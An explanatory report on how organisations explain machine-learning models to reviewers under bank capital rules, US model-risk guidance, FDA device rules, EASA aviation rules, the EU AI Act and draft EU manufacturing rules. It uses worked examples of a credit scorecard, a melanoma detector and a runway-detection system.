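# Explaining AI models to human reviewers before use in regulated settings

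## What has to be explained, and to whom

Hospitals, banks, aircraft makers and medicine manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict, classify and recommend. Before they rely on an AI tool, someone usually has to judge whether it is fit for the job, and that person often asks how it works as well as how often it is right. Explaining how the tool works is called explainability, or sometimes interpretability.

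Conventional software rarely raises the problem in this form, because a programmer wrote its rules and another programmer can read them. In machine learning, a training program goes through records of past cases and adjusts numbers inside the model until the model's outputs fit those records. The finished model may hold millions of these numbers, and none of them means anything to a reader on its own. Bank supervisors worried about this long before the current wave of AI. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned against rating borrowers with a "black box" that bank staff do not understand well, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) recall in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements.

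### The model, the system and the people

The model is the trained component that turns inputs into a prediction, a classification or an action. The AI system is the model together with the software, people and procedures around it. A lender's model might only assign each applicant a risk class. The system also includes the program that fetches the credit record, the screen that shows the result, the loan officer who reads it and the procedure for overruling it. A reviewer who studies only the model can miss faults elsewhere in the system. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US bank regulators, warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it. A case for approval therefore starts from the intended use, a written statement of the task, users, inputs and conditions that the approval will cover.

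Two groups of people need explanations, for different purposes. A reviewer, such as an internal validator, an assessor at a certification body or a regulator's examiner, judges before use whether the organisation may use the model. An operator, such as a clinician, pilot or loan officer, works with the outputs afterwards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made a similar distinction in its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, where engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need deep insight into the design, while pilots and air traffic controllers need to understand how the system reached a particular result. Operators may also have very little time, so EASA expects short explanations in urgent situations. People affected by a decision, such as a refused borrower, may have their own right to an explanation, but that is a separate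 duty.

A model is explainable to a particular audience, and the international standards bodies include the audience in their definition. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The vocabulary is otherwise unsettled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for giving reasons for its output, and they point out that the US standards institute NIST uses the two words the other way round. Anyone preparing a case does better to ask what the reviewer wants to know than to rely on either word.

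### Kinds of explanation

Take an imaginary bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default. Its model is a scorecard with three lines:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Each missed payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +3 |
| More than two years in the current job | −1 |

The model classes anyone with five points or more as likely to default.

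This is a readable model, meaning a person can inspect its structure and follow it. Short decision trees are also readable, as are additive models, which calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up. Models become less readable as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a scorecard with two hundred lines would not be readable in practice.

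A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. For the scorecard, the explanation might be that missed payments matter most, heavy debt counts as much as one and a half missed payments, and a steady job offsets half of one. It also shows that an applicant with no missed payments can never score more than three, so the model will pass them even if their debts are five times their income, which the bank may not have intended.

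A local explanation gives the reasons for one output. An applicant with two missed payments, debts at 45% of income and three years in the same job scores 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, and the model predicts default. With debts below 40%, the score would have been 3 and the prediction would have changed. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, while individual customers mostly want local ones. A reviewer who sees only local explanations could read many of them without noticing the gap for heavily indebted applicants with clean records.

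Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a model that averages several hundred decision trees over forty inputs, among them the applicant's postcode. Nobody can follow that by reading it. The bank can still produce a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a separate method applied after training. One such method changes an applicant's details slightly, runs the model again and reports which changes moved the result. (EASA uses "post hoc" for what is here a local explanation, a trap for anyone reading across industries.)

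Unlike the scorecard, a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. If everyone from one district in the bank's records had missed payments and nobody else had, a post-hoc method might report that the model relies on missed payments when it relies on the postcode. Both accounts fit every past case, but they predict different decisions for an applicant from that district with a clean record. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, make the general point that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, and only one matches the process that produced them. Without access to that process, the only way to find where an explanation departs from the model is to keep probing. They accept a merely plausible account when the aim is to make a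 service robot easier to live with, but for compliance work they want the true reason.

Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and experts may be more likely to confuse the two. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports 2023 research in which laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it fitted what they already believed. For example, an experienced credit officer who expects missed payments to matter may accept an explanation that names them without asking for evidence that the model used them.

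### Three questions a reviewer may ask

**Does it perform well enough?** The bank can answer this without explaining the model, by comparing its outputs with what actually happened in cases not used in training. It would hold back some of its old loans, preferably from a later period than the training data, run the model on them and count how many predicted defaulters defaulted and how many defaulters the model missed. The Federal Reserve calls this outcomes analysis. The bank also has to define "well enough", for instance by setting a threshold in advance or requiring the new model to beat the old scorecard.

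**Why does it give these outputs?** The evidence for a readable model is its structure and a record of why the developers chose those inputs, data and assumptions, while for a black box it is post-hoc explanations and tests of their faithfulness to the model. Good performance cannot replace either kind of evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proves a related limit concerning hidden causes.

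Suppose that 30 of 100 past borrowers with two missed payments defaulted. One analyst thinks missed payments reveal carelessness with money and counts 90 of the 100 as careless. Another attributes most of them to bad luck and counts 10. Both accounts fit the same 30 defaults. In symbols, let *o* be everything the bank recorded and *z* the hidden trait. Any rule *q*(*z* | *o*) for assigning the trait gives a joint distribution *p*(*o*)*q*(*z* | *o*), and summing that over *z* returns *p*(*o*), the distribution of the records. More data of the same kind will not help, since even perfect knowledge of *p*(*o*) does not determine which rule is right. A readable model does not solve the problem either, because the bank can show exactly how the scorecard adds up its points and still not know whether a missed payment reflects carelessness or bad luck. A reviewer can reasonably demand an accurate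 account of the model's computation, but claims about the borrowers' character need separate evidence.

**Where will it fail?** Average accuracy reveals little about this, because a model can be right 95% of the time and still be wrong about nearly everyone in a small group. The evidence comes from tests on subgroups, rare or damaged inputs, and conditions at the edge of the intended use, along with a description of what the training data left out. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants whether their validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should *not* be used for. Explanations can help too, as the scorecard's treatment of heavily indebted applicants showed. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Marking the decisive part of the image explains only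 that mistake, while explaining how the training data led to it may help reviewers predict where else the system will make it.

### Three ways to organise approval

In one arrangement, an outside authority gives permission before use. Euro-area banks, for example, apply to the European Central Bank (ECB) for permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB revises guide to internal models* (2025) notes that the revised guide clarifies senior management's responsibility for having those applications ready. The reviewer did not build the model and does not work for the applicant, so the review depends heavily on what the applicant provides. EASA advises authorities to work out early which documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and what they can examine themselves.

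In other settings, the organisation reviews its own model, and inspectors may look at that work later. US banks validate most of their models this way, usually before first use, though the Federal Reserve accepts earlier use when the business need is urgent, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. Because the reviewers are the developers' colleagues, the Federal Reserve wants them to have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. Its guidance is not itself enforceable, but supervisors can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

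A tool may not need prior approval if its user can check its reasoning. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes four criteria that software advising clinicians must meet to fall outside medical device regulation. One is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation. For this, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, together with the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. The clinician in effect does the reviewer's job for each patient. Because this takes time, the FDA does not extend the exemption to urgent decisions. Software that analyses medical images is also excluded, because it fails a different criterion. EASA has a similar exemption, under which a tool may need no qualification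 if somebody fully and independently verifies its *outputs*, even if nobody understands how it reached them.

### How much is enough

Ramachandram and colleagues found that few regulations define a sufficient explanation and most do not specify how to evaluate one. The ECB wants machine-learning models to be "adequately explainable", according to A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). EASA wants a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that a general threshold is possible, because explainability comes in degrees and an assessor asked whether a model is explainable may have to answer "yes, to a certain extent".

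*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a firmer criterion, under which an explanation has to cover the whole model and each part of the explanation needs a hypothesis, evidence and a verification. The researchers tested it on PREDICT, a model endorsed by New Zealand's health ministry that estimates five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from 12 inputs. An AI tool drafted the explanation in about 15 minutes, and the researchers spent about two hours refining it. They suggest that regulators could approve models that meet the criterion and reject the rest or confine them to research. But PREDICT is a small model that the researchers already knew well. Explaining a large neural network might take longer, and the explanation might not cover the whole model.

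For now, then, an applicant has to settle with the reviewer what will count as enough, preferably before building anything. The rest of the work follows in a fairly natural order:

1. Find out which form of approval applies, who the reviewer is and what that person must see.
2. Choose between a readable model and a black box, and be ready to justify the extra complexity.
3. Produce the explanations and test whether they are faithful.
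4. Write the file that the reviewer will read.
5. Test whether reviewers who have the file and the explanations can actually find faults in the model.
6. Introduce the model in stages, perhaps starting with a silent trial, in which it runs on live data but nobody who could act on its outputs sees them.
7. Decide which checks must come before use and which must continue afterwards, since drift, a change in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes, can make the original evidence out of date.

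General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, complicate nearly every step, starting with the statement of intended use.

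## When an outside authority must agree before use

Euro-area banks need an outside authority's agreement to use the models that set their capital requirements. Medical device makers need it for most of the AI software they sell in the United States, and aircraft makers need it for the design of aircraft and their equipment. The European Union's AI Act affects all three industries, but it lets providers assess many systems themselves.

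### Bank capital models

A bank must hold capital against possible losses. It can calculate the amount with a standard formula or its own model. A model that rates borrowers as safer lets the bank hold less capital, so the supervisor has good reason to examine the model before the bank uses it. In June 2024, the banks that the ECB supervises directly used internal models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure, according to the ECB's press release of July 2025.

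The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation obliges the ECB to grant a bank permission to use a model when the bank meets the regulation's conditions. The ECB investigates the model, makes a decision, and monitors the model afterwards. If a bank has permission for a traditional model, the ECB expects it to treat a switch to a mostly machine-learning design as a material change, which needs new permission. Once the bank has that permission, it normally has three months to start using the new model.

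The ECB (2026) guide to internal models, last revised in June, sets out what the bank has to explain. The section on machine learning dates from July 2025, and the only change listed for June 2026 was the removal of material on a separate credit-risk parameter. The ECB presents the guide, which is not law, as its understanding of the existing rules, and where the guide describes a "best practice", a bank may comply in some other way. But the ECB also decides on the application, so a bank that departs from the guide should be ready to argue from the regulation itself.

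The machine-learning section covers complex models that are hard to explain, typically with many parameters, highly non-linear relationships or a need for a lot of data. It excludes linear and logistic regression, so the imaginary bank's three-line scorecard would not be covered if a logistic regression had produced the points. The section would cover the tree model that replaced the scorecard. Expectations also depend on where the bank uses the technique, and are lower for a method that only helps prepare the data than for one that produces the rating.

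The ECB expects a bank to justify its model's complexity and avoid unnecessary complexity. The bank has to weigh the extra difficulty against the gain in performance and any benefit to its decisions and risk control. The guide sets no minimum gain. The imaginary bank would probably start by showing how much better the trees pick out defaulters than the scorecard does, using borrowers from a later period than the training data. Its validators would then have to challenge that comparison and check whether the result holds with a different random start to the training or different hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training.

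**Inputs.** EU law requires the inputs to form a reasonable and effective basis for the prediction, and the ECB concludes that a bank using many inputs has more to justify. The ECB also wants an economic rationale for them, developed with business staff. The postcode may predict default well, but it could be difficult to defend because the bank would have to explain what about a district makes its residents more likely to default.

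The law requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". When the relationship between inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to support its estimates with both global and local explainability techniques. Global techniques should measure how much each input contributes across all predictions and show how the output changes with it. Local techniques should give the contribution of the main inputs to a single prediction. If the tree model rated borrowers with three missed payments as safer than borrowers with two, a reviewer would want to know whether that reflects something real about the borrowers or an accident of the training data.

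The ECB's guide requires explanations to be at least robust, accurate and actionable, so that people can exercise informed judgement over the model's output. It defines only "actionable", which means that the reader could do something with the explanation, such as override a rating. "Accurate" presumably includes faithfulness to the model, but the guide prescribes no test for it. The bank must document the techniques it uses and their weaknesses, especially where a technique is itself a model. Validators must analyse at least once a year whether the techniques are suitable.

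The ECB expects developers, validators, auditors, users, senior managers and the board to have enough expertise for their own duties. It also wants each group to get an explanation detailed enough for its own use of the model, and to know how complex the underlying model is. A board member should be able to discuss what could go wrong with the capital figure, but does not need to understand the training algorithm.

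According to the ECB, validators have to use explainability techniques as a diagnostic tool to identify circumstances in which the model does not work, and to find out why its performance deteriorates or its estimates differ from actual outcomes. Suppose defaults in one region run at twice the predicted rate. An explanation could show that the model relies heavily on job tenure, which would lead the validators to ask whether a large local employer has closed.

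**Rebuilding the model.** A qualified outsider should be able to understand and replicate the model from its documentation. For machine learning, this can mean storing the random seeds used in training and sometimes the exact order of the training records, because some algorithms give different results when the order changes. This information also lets a reviewer confirm that the model in the file is the one the bank tested.

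Banks commonly train a model to rank borrowers and then use the same borrowers to estimate the default rate in each grade. The ECB warns that a machine-learning model may fit its training data so closely that the estimated default rates are wrong. For example, the safest grade might have a default rate of 0.5% in the training data but 1% among new borrowers. The bank would then hold too little capital against loans to those new borrowers. Even a faithful explanation of the ranking would not reveal this error, so the bank has to test for it separately.

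Staff sometimes override the model's rating with their own. The ECB treats many overrides, or many poor reasons for them, as a strong sign that the model's design may be at fault. Before overriding a rating, staff should understand what drove it and consult the relevant explanations, and the ECB advises banks to record which explanation techniques staff consulted each time. The quality of local explanations therefore becomes visible after approval, because a credit officer who cannot understand them will struggle to justify an override.

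The bank must also write down where it will use the model, what the model does there and what its limits are, which is in effect a statement of intended use. Most of the guide's expectations cover work the bank must do and document, and the assessors judge the result case by case.

### Medical devices in the United States

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the main ones:

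- A 510(k) notification is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, in its intended use, technology and performance.
- A De Novo request is for low- or moderate-risk devices that are novel.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995. Most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology, and most went through the 510(k) route. Decision support software that meets the exemption criteria does not need FDA authorisation.

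The regulatory route affects what the applicant has to explain. A 510(k) applicant may compare an AI device with one that contains no AI, provided the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The reviewer mainly judges whether the new device does the same job as safely and as well as the old one. The applicant can show much of that with performance tests, without explaining the model's reasoning.

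FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued in January 2025, is the main text on what an application should contain about AI. It covers all the routes above and a few rarer ones. It was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA moved completion of the guidance from its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even the final version will not bind applicants, who can use another approach if it satisfies the underlying law. The draft is still the best available indication of what an FDA reviewer will ask, though reviewers can request more information than it lists.

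Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean the tuning they do while building a model. The FDA uses the word to mean objective evidence that the finished device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and wants applicants not to use it in the developers' sense. A company that reports its tuning results as "validation" could wrongly suggest that it has tested the device independently.

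Suppose a company has built software that examines photographs of skin and flags possible melanoma. The FDA would first want the company to describe the device, including the fact that it uses AI, its inputs and which cameras they come from, its outputs, and how the AI serves the intended use. The company would also describe who will read the output, what training they need, and how much the device automates compared with current practice. If a clinic can change the alert threshold or switch off a heatmap, the company should explain who may do so and how the change could affect decisions. Screenshots, sample reports or a recorded demonstration can show the reviewer what a clinician will see.

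A separate part of the application covers the model's technical characteristics and how the company developed it. The labelling, which includes the instructions for users, should describe more simply the model's general design, the data used to build and test it, its performance with confidence intervals, and how that performance varies between groups of patients, sites and types of equipment. It should also state the model's known limitations. The FDA gives the example of training data that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as the diagnosis.

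The company must also consider what could happen if users misunderstand this information. The FDA wants the risk assessment to include missing or unclear information as a source of harm, and it notes that the logic behind an output may be hard to follow. An on-screen warning can count as a control for such a risk, but a company that relies on one should explain how it reduces the risk.

The draft is especially detailed about data, because the FDA regards the model as part of a device's mechanism of action. The company would have to say where and when it collected the photographs, how well they represent the intended patients, and which ones it removed. It would also have to explain how it established which lesions were melanomas. If clinicians decided this, the FDA wants to know their qualifications, whether they worked without seeing each other's answers, and how much they disagreed. Test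 data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and the developers should not have had access to the test data.

Some melanoma photographs include a ruler, and a model can learn to associate the ruler with disease. If the test photographs contain rulers in the same pattern, the model will score well on them too, so good results will not reveal the fault. The bank model had a similar fault, relying on postcodes when everyone thought it was using missed payments. The FDA mainly guards against this by having applicants document their data and test on photographs from elsewhere. A heatmap that highlighted the ruler might also expose the problem, but the draft does not make post-hoc explanations a general condition of approval. Instead, the FDA asks the company to explain any such display that the device includes.

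The ECB requires a bank with a hard-to-interpret model to explain how each input affects the output, while the FDA lets a device maker rely more on representative data, independent tests and clear information for users. A company with an unfamiliar technique or test method can ask for the FDA's view before applying, through the Q-Submission programme. It can also seek advance approval for planned changes to the model.

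### Aviation in the European Union

EASA certifies the design of aircraft and their equipment. Applicants normally show which written requirement each part of their software implements, so a reviewer can trace from the requirement to the software or back. They can't do this for a trained neural network, because no particular number inside it implements a particular requirement.

In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. The notice is a consultation document and is not binding. Even after the acceptable means of compliance are adopted, applicants may propose another way of meeting the same requirement. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general provisions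 to the rules for each area of aviation, and it issued a further concept paper in June 2026. Applicants should check whether the second proposal has been published, and agree early with EASA which text will apply to their project.

EASA's 2024 guidance distinguishes explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators from those for operators. This distinction could apply to a system that finds the runway in a camera image and helps the pilot line up for landing.

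For the first group, the applicant lists everyone, apart from the operators, who will need explanations during the system's life. It records their expertise, what they need to know and the methods that will meet those needs. Engineers and certifiers might want evidence that the network finds a runway by its edges and markings rather than by the fields around the airports in the training data. They have weeks to study this evidence and can ask for further tests. An accident investigator would need recordings of what the camera saw, what the system reported and any warnings it gave.

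A pilot on final approach has only seconds, so a useful explanation might be an outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera image, with a warning when confidence falls or when visibility is worse than the system was designed for. A detailed map of the network's internal activity could be dangerous at that point, though it could be valuable to an engineer. EASA expects explanations for pilots to be clear, relevant to the decision and available in time, and its expectations also depend on how much the system does on its own.

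The certifier has to judge both the explanation shown to pilots and the technical evidence about the network. The explanation is part of the design, so the applicant needs evidence that pilots understand it and respond correctly. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because pilots may misread a display even when the technical evidence is good, or like it even when the network uses the wrong features.

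### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is directly binding law. A provider that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model is both.

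The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those for medical devices. A system is also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, marking exams or assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some systems used for these purposes if they do not materially influence decisions, but not if they profile people.

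Three articles deal with explanation, each for a different moment.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must let authorities and assessors judge whether the system complies. It must cover the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. A developer can meet some of these requirements for a black-box model by describing how it built and trained the model. The relevance of the parameters is harder to describe without some analysis of how the finished model behaves.

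Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any capability to provide information relevant to explaining the output. That qualifier allows a system that gives no reasons for individual outputs, as long as the deployer can still interpret them properly.

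Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it while it runs can understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. An explanation can support this oversight, but one that merely makes the output more persuasive would undermine it.

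None of the three articles prescribes a method or a score. Depending on the use, a provider could satisfy a careful assessor with a readable model, post-hoc explanations, or thorough testing and clear instructions. The Act is fairly precise about which documents an applicant must produce, but much less so about how good the explanation in them must be.

Article 43 determines who does the assessment:

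- For most purposes on the Annex III list, including credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. No outside authority has to agree first.
- For biometric systems on the list, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider can choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body.
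- For products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the product's own law, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the purposes on the Annex III list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Systems already in use on those dates mostly stay outside the duties until their design changes significantly. A provider planning a 2027 launch has some choice over timing, but a model it expects to redesign in 2029 will need the documentation anyway.

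### One product under two regimes

Suppose the imaginary bank wants to use its tree model for household mortgages. It needs the ECB's permission to base its capital on the model. The "use test" in banking law also requires the bank to use the model's ratings in running its business, including its lending decisions, and not only to calculate capital. The model will therefore help decide whether to lend to individual people, which puts it on the AI Act's high-risk list from December 2027. The ECB identifies the use test as the way the Act could affect capital models. A model that rates only large companies would not fall under the same entry on the list, which covers the creditworthiness of natural persons.

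The ECB checks whether the capital figure is sound, while the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. A model could predict losses accurately across the whole portfolio and still treat a small group of applicants badly, so ECB permission would not show that the bank complies with the Act. However, the bank can use much of the same evidence for both reviews. It can keep the Act's technical documentation with its banking records, and the local explanations that help credit officers with overrides can also support human oversight under Article 14. National financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act against banks, but the ECB may also consider prudential risks that arise when a bank breaks other laws.

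The company needs the FDA's authorisation to sell the melanoma software in the United States, where the AI Act does not apply. In the EU, a notified body must assess the software under the Medical Device Regulation, and from August 2028 that body is also due to check the AI Act's requirements, using a single technical file. FDA authorisation does not replace either check. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of this combined procedure and applying the Act's requirements through the device rules, so the company should confirm the current position before planning its assessment.

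Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to the runway system. Instead, the Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules. The aircraft maker deals only with EASA, whose specifications are meant to incorporate the relevant parts of the Act.

| | Who decides | What the applicant must explain | How binding is the text? | Position in December 2026 |
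|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank capital models** | The ECB | Why the complexity is worthwhile, why each input belongs, how inputs affect results overall and in single cases, and the limits of the explanation methods | The regulation is law; the guide gives the ECB's reading of it | Machine-learning section in use since July 2025; guide last revised in June 2026 |
| **US medical devices** | The FDA | What the device does, how the company built and tested the model, what data it used, and what users need to know | Device law binds; the guidance only recommends | The January 2025 guidance was still a draft in October 2026; completion is a priority for fiscal 2027 |
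| **EU aviation** | EASA | Technical evidence for engineers, certifiers and investigators; timely explanations for pilots and controllers | Existing safety rules bind; the AI provisions are a proposal | First proposal issued in November 2025, concept paper in June 2026; second proposal planned for 2026 |
| **EU AI Act** | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for many products and some biometric systems | The system's logic and design choices, how to interpret its output, and how people can oversee it | Law | High-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products |

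## When the organisation's own reviewers decide

For many uses, nobody outside the organisation examines a model before it is used. A colleague of the developers decides whether the explanation is good enough, and an inspector may read the same documents months or years later. US banks already work this way, and medicine manufacturers would do so under draft EU rules. For some US decision-support software, the clinicians who use it do the checking.

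### US bank models

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on model risk on April 17, 2026. Bankers call it SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. It replaced SR 11-7, from 2011. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

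The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no such theory behind them. If the imaginary bank were American, the guidance would cover its model with several hundred trees but probably not its three-line scorecard, assuming a committee had simply agreed on the points.

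How closely the bank should review a model depends on how much of its business relies on the output and what it uses the output for. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to keep a record of it and watch whether it becomes more important. The bank should fully review a model that helps decide thousands of mortgage applications.

SR 26-2 uses the term "effective challenge" for the criticism validators should provide. Suppose a validator suspects the tree model relies too much on postcodes. She might ask the developers to retrain it without them and compare the results. If accuracy barely falls, she should be able to insist on the simpler version. She does not provide effective challenge if she can only write a critical memo that the business then ignores.

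Validators also judge **conceptual soundness**, which is whether the model's design makes sense. They examine the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developers' own tests. For a traditional model, much of this means checking theory. For example, an economist can explain why heavy debts should raise the risk of default and check whether the formula reflects that. A model built from several hundred decision trees has no theory of borrowers to check. The guidance accepts that other assessments may be more practical for such models, such as interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models.

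Interpretability measures and benchmarking provide different evidence. An interpretability measure might show that postcode contributes more to the tree model's predictions than missed payments do. Benchmarking might mean running the old scorecard on the same applicants and studying the cases where the two models disagree. A bank could do this without explaining the tree model. The comparison would reveal unexpected results, but the validators would still have to find out why they occurred. It could also miss a fault that both models share, for instance if the bank had built both from records in which one district was badly over-represented. A validator with enough time would do better to use both methods.

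The exception that allows urgent use before validation is complete might apply if criminals had found a way around a bank's fraud checks. The bank could start using a new detection model while validators were still working on it, but it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations. The exception doesn't allow the bank to skip validation.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. But if the tree model caused large losses, an examiner could still ask what the validators had known about it and what the bank had done in response.

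The law firm Davis Polk regards the guidance's non-binding status as a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as binding. The firm also notes that many people found the old text too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. The new version relies more on general principles, which each bank adapts to its size and risks, and sets no fixed interval for repeating a validation.

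The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, also withdrew a booklet for OCC examiners. This change is less prominent but affects explanation more directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet for one of the clearest US expectations on explainability, that when a model's conceptual soundness is hard to evaluate, someone should determine whether the model is explainable enough for its particular use. SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures only as an option. American banks now have less official text on explainability than in 2025, though their validators can still ask the old booklet's question. The three regulators said in April that they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

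### Implied and explicit duties to explain

SR 26-2 says little about explanation, which is common in model-risk guidelines. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues (2025) reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that only a couple mentioned explainability by name. They argue that the guidelines require it anyway. Directors must understand models well enough to challenge them, developers must document the theory and logic, and validators must judge whether the design is sound. The 2011 US guidance also expected business staff to question a model's assumptions when its outputs made no sense. All of this would be difficult with a model that nobody could explain.

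Under the guidelines, firms should also rate each model's risk and examine the riskiest ones most closely. A complex model usually gets a high rating, partly because people struggle to understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the models that require the most explanation are therefore the hardest to explain.

They suggest that regulators could grant waivers for models that fall somewhat short of the explainability standard but clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones. In return, the firm would frequently test whether the model gives stable results, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight and perhaps install a "circuit breaker" that stops the model in extreme conditions. Where failure would do serious damage, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. This seems more honest than calling a weak explanation adequate, because the firm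 would have to admit that the explanation falls short. But the safeguards mostly catch faults after they start to affect outputs, whereas an explanation might reveal them earlier.

Canada has moved towards stating the duty openly. Its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on May 1, 2027, and brings explainability into four stages of a model's life:

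- When proposing the model, its owner considers how much explainability the use requires and whether a black box would need other controls.
- During development, the firm sets explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers.
- During review, people independent of the developers evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.
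- At deployment, the firm checks those requirements again and gets the explanations to the people who need them.

OSFI added much of this after firms asked for more guidance on explainability, according to the letter it published with *Guideline E-23*. The guideline still sets no threshold for explainability, so a Canadian insurer has to decide how much explanation a pricing model needs. It should record its reasons before the developers have a finished model to defend.

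E-23 also distinguishes the reviewer, who reports findings and recommends a decision, from the approver, often a committee, who makes it. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating controls or if the model's "stakeholder group" justifies using it anyway. OSFI's definition of stakeholders includes the developers and the business unit that wants the model. Read literally, this lets the people with most to gain from approval supply the justification for it. A careful firm would at least have the reviewer comment on that justification before the approver sees it.

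Firms also asked OSFI for time to validate updates to models bought from vendors after installing them. OSFI refused a general grace period but said that firms could have an exceptions policy that lets them use a model for limited, specific purposes before validation is complete. It made no allowance for firms whose vendors refuse to share documentation, so those firms still have to obtain what they need.

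### A vial-inspection model

Medicine manufacturers in the EU follow rules known as good manufacturing practice (GMP). Inspectors visit factories to check compliance, but the manufacturer tests and approves most of its own equipment and software. In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of the first GMP annex on AI, written with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. The draft, *Annex 22*, applies to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes generative AI from these critical tasks.

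In a hypothetical factory that fills glass vials with an injectable medicine, trained inspectors check each vial for cracks, particles and badly fitted stoppers. The company wants a camera and a neural network to do this instead.

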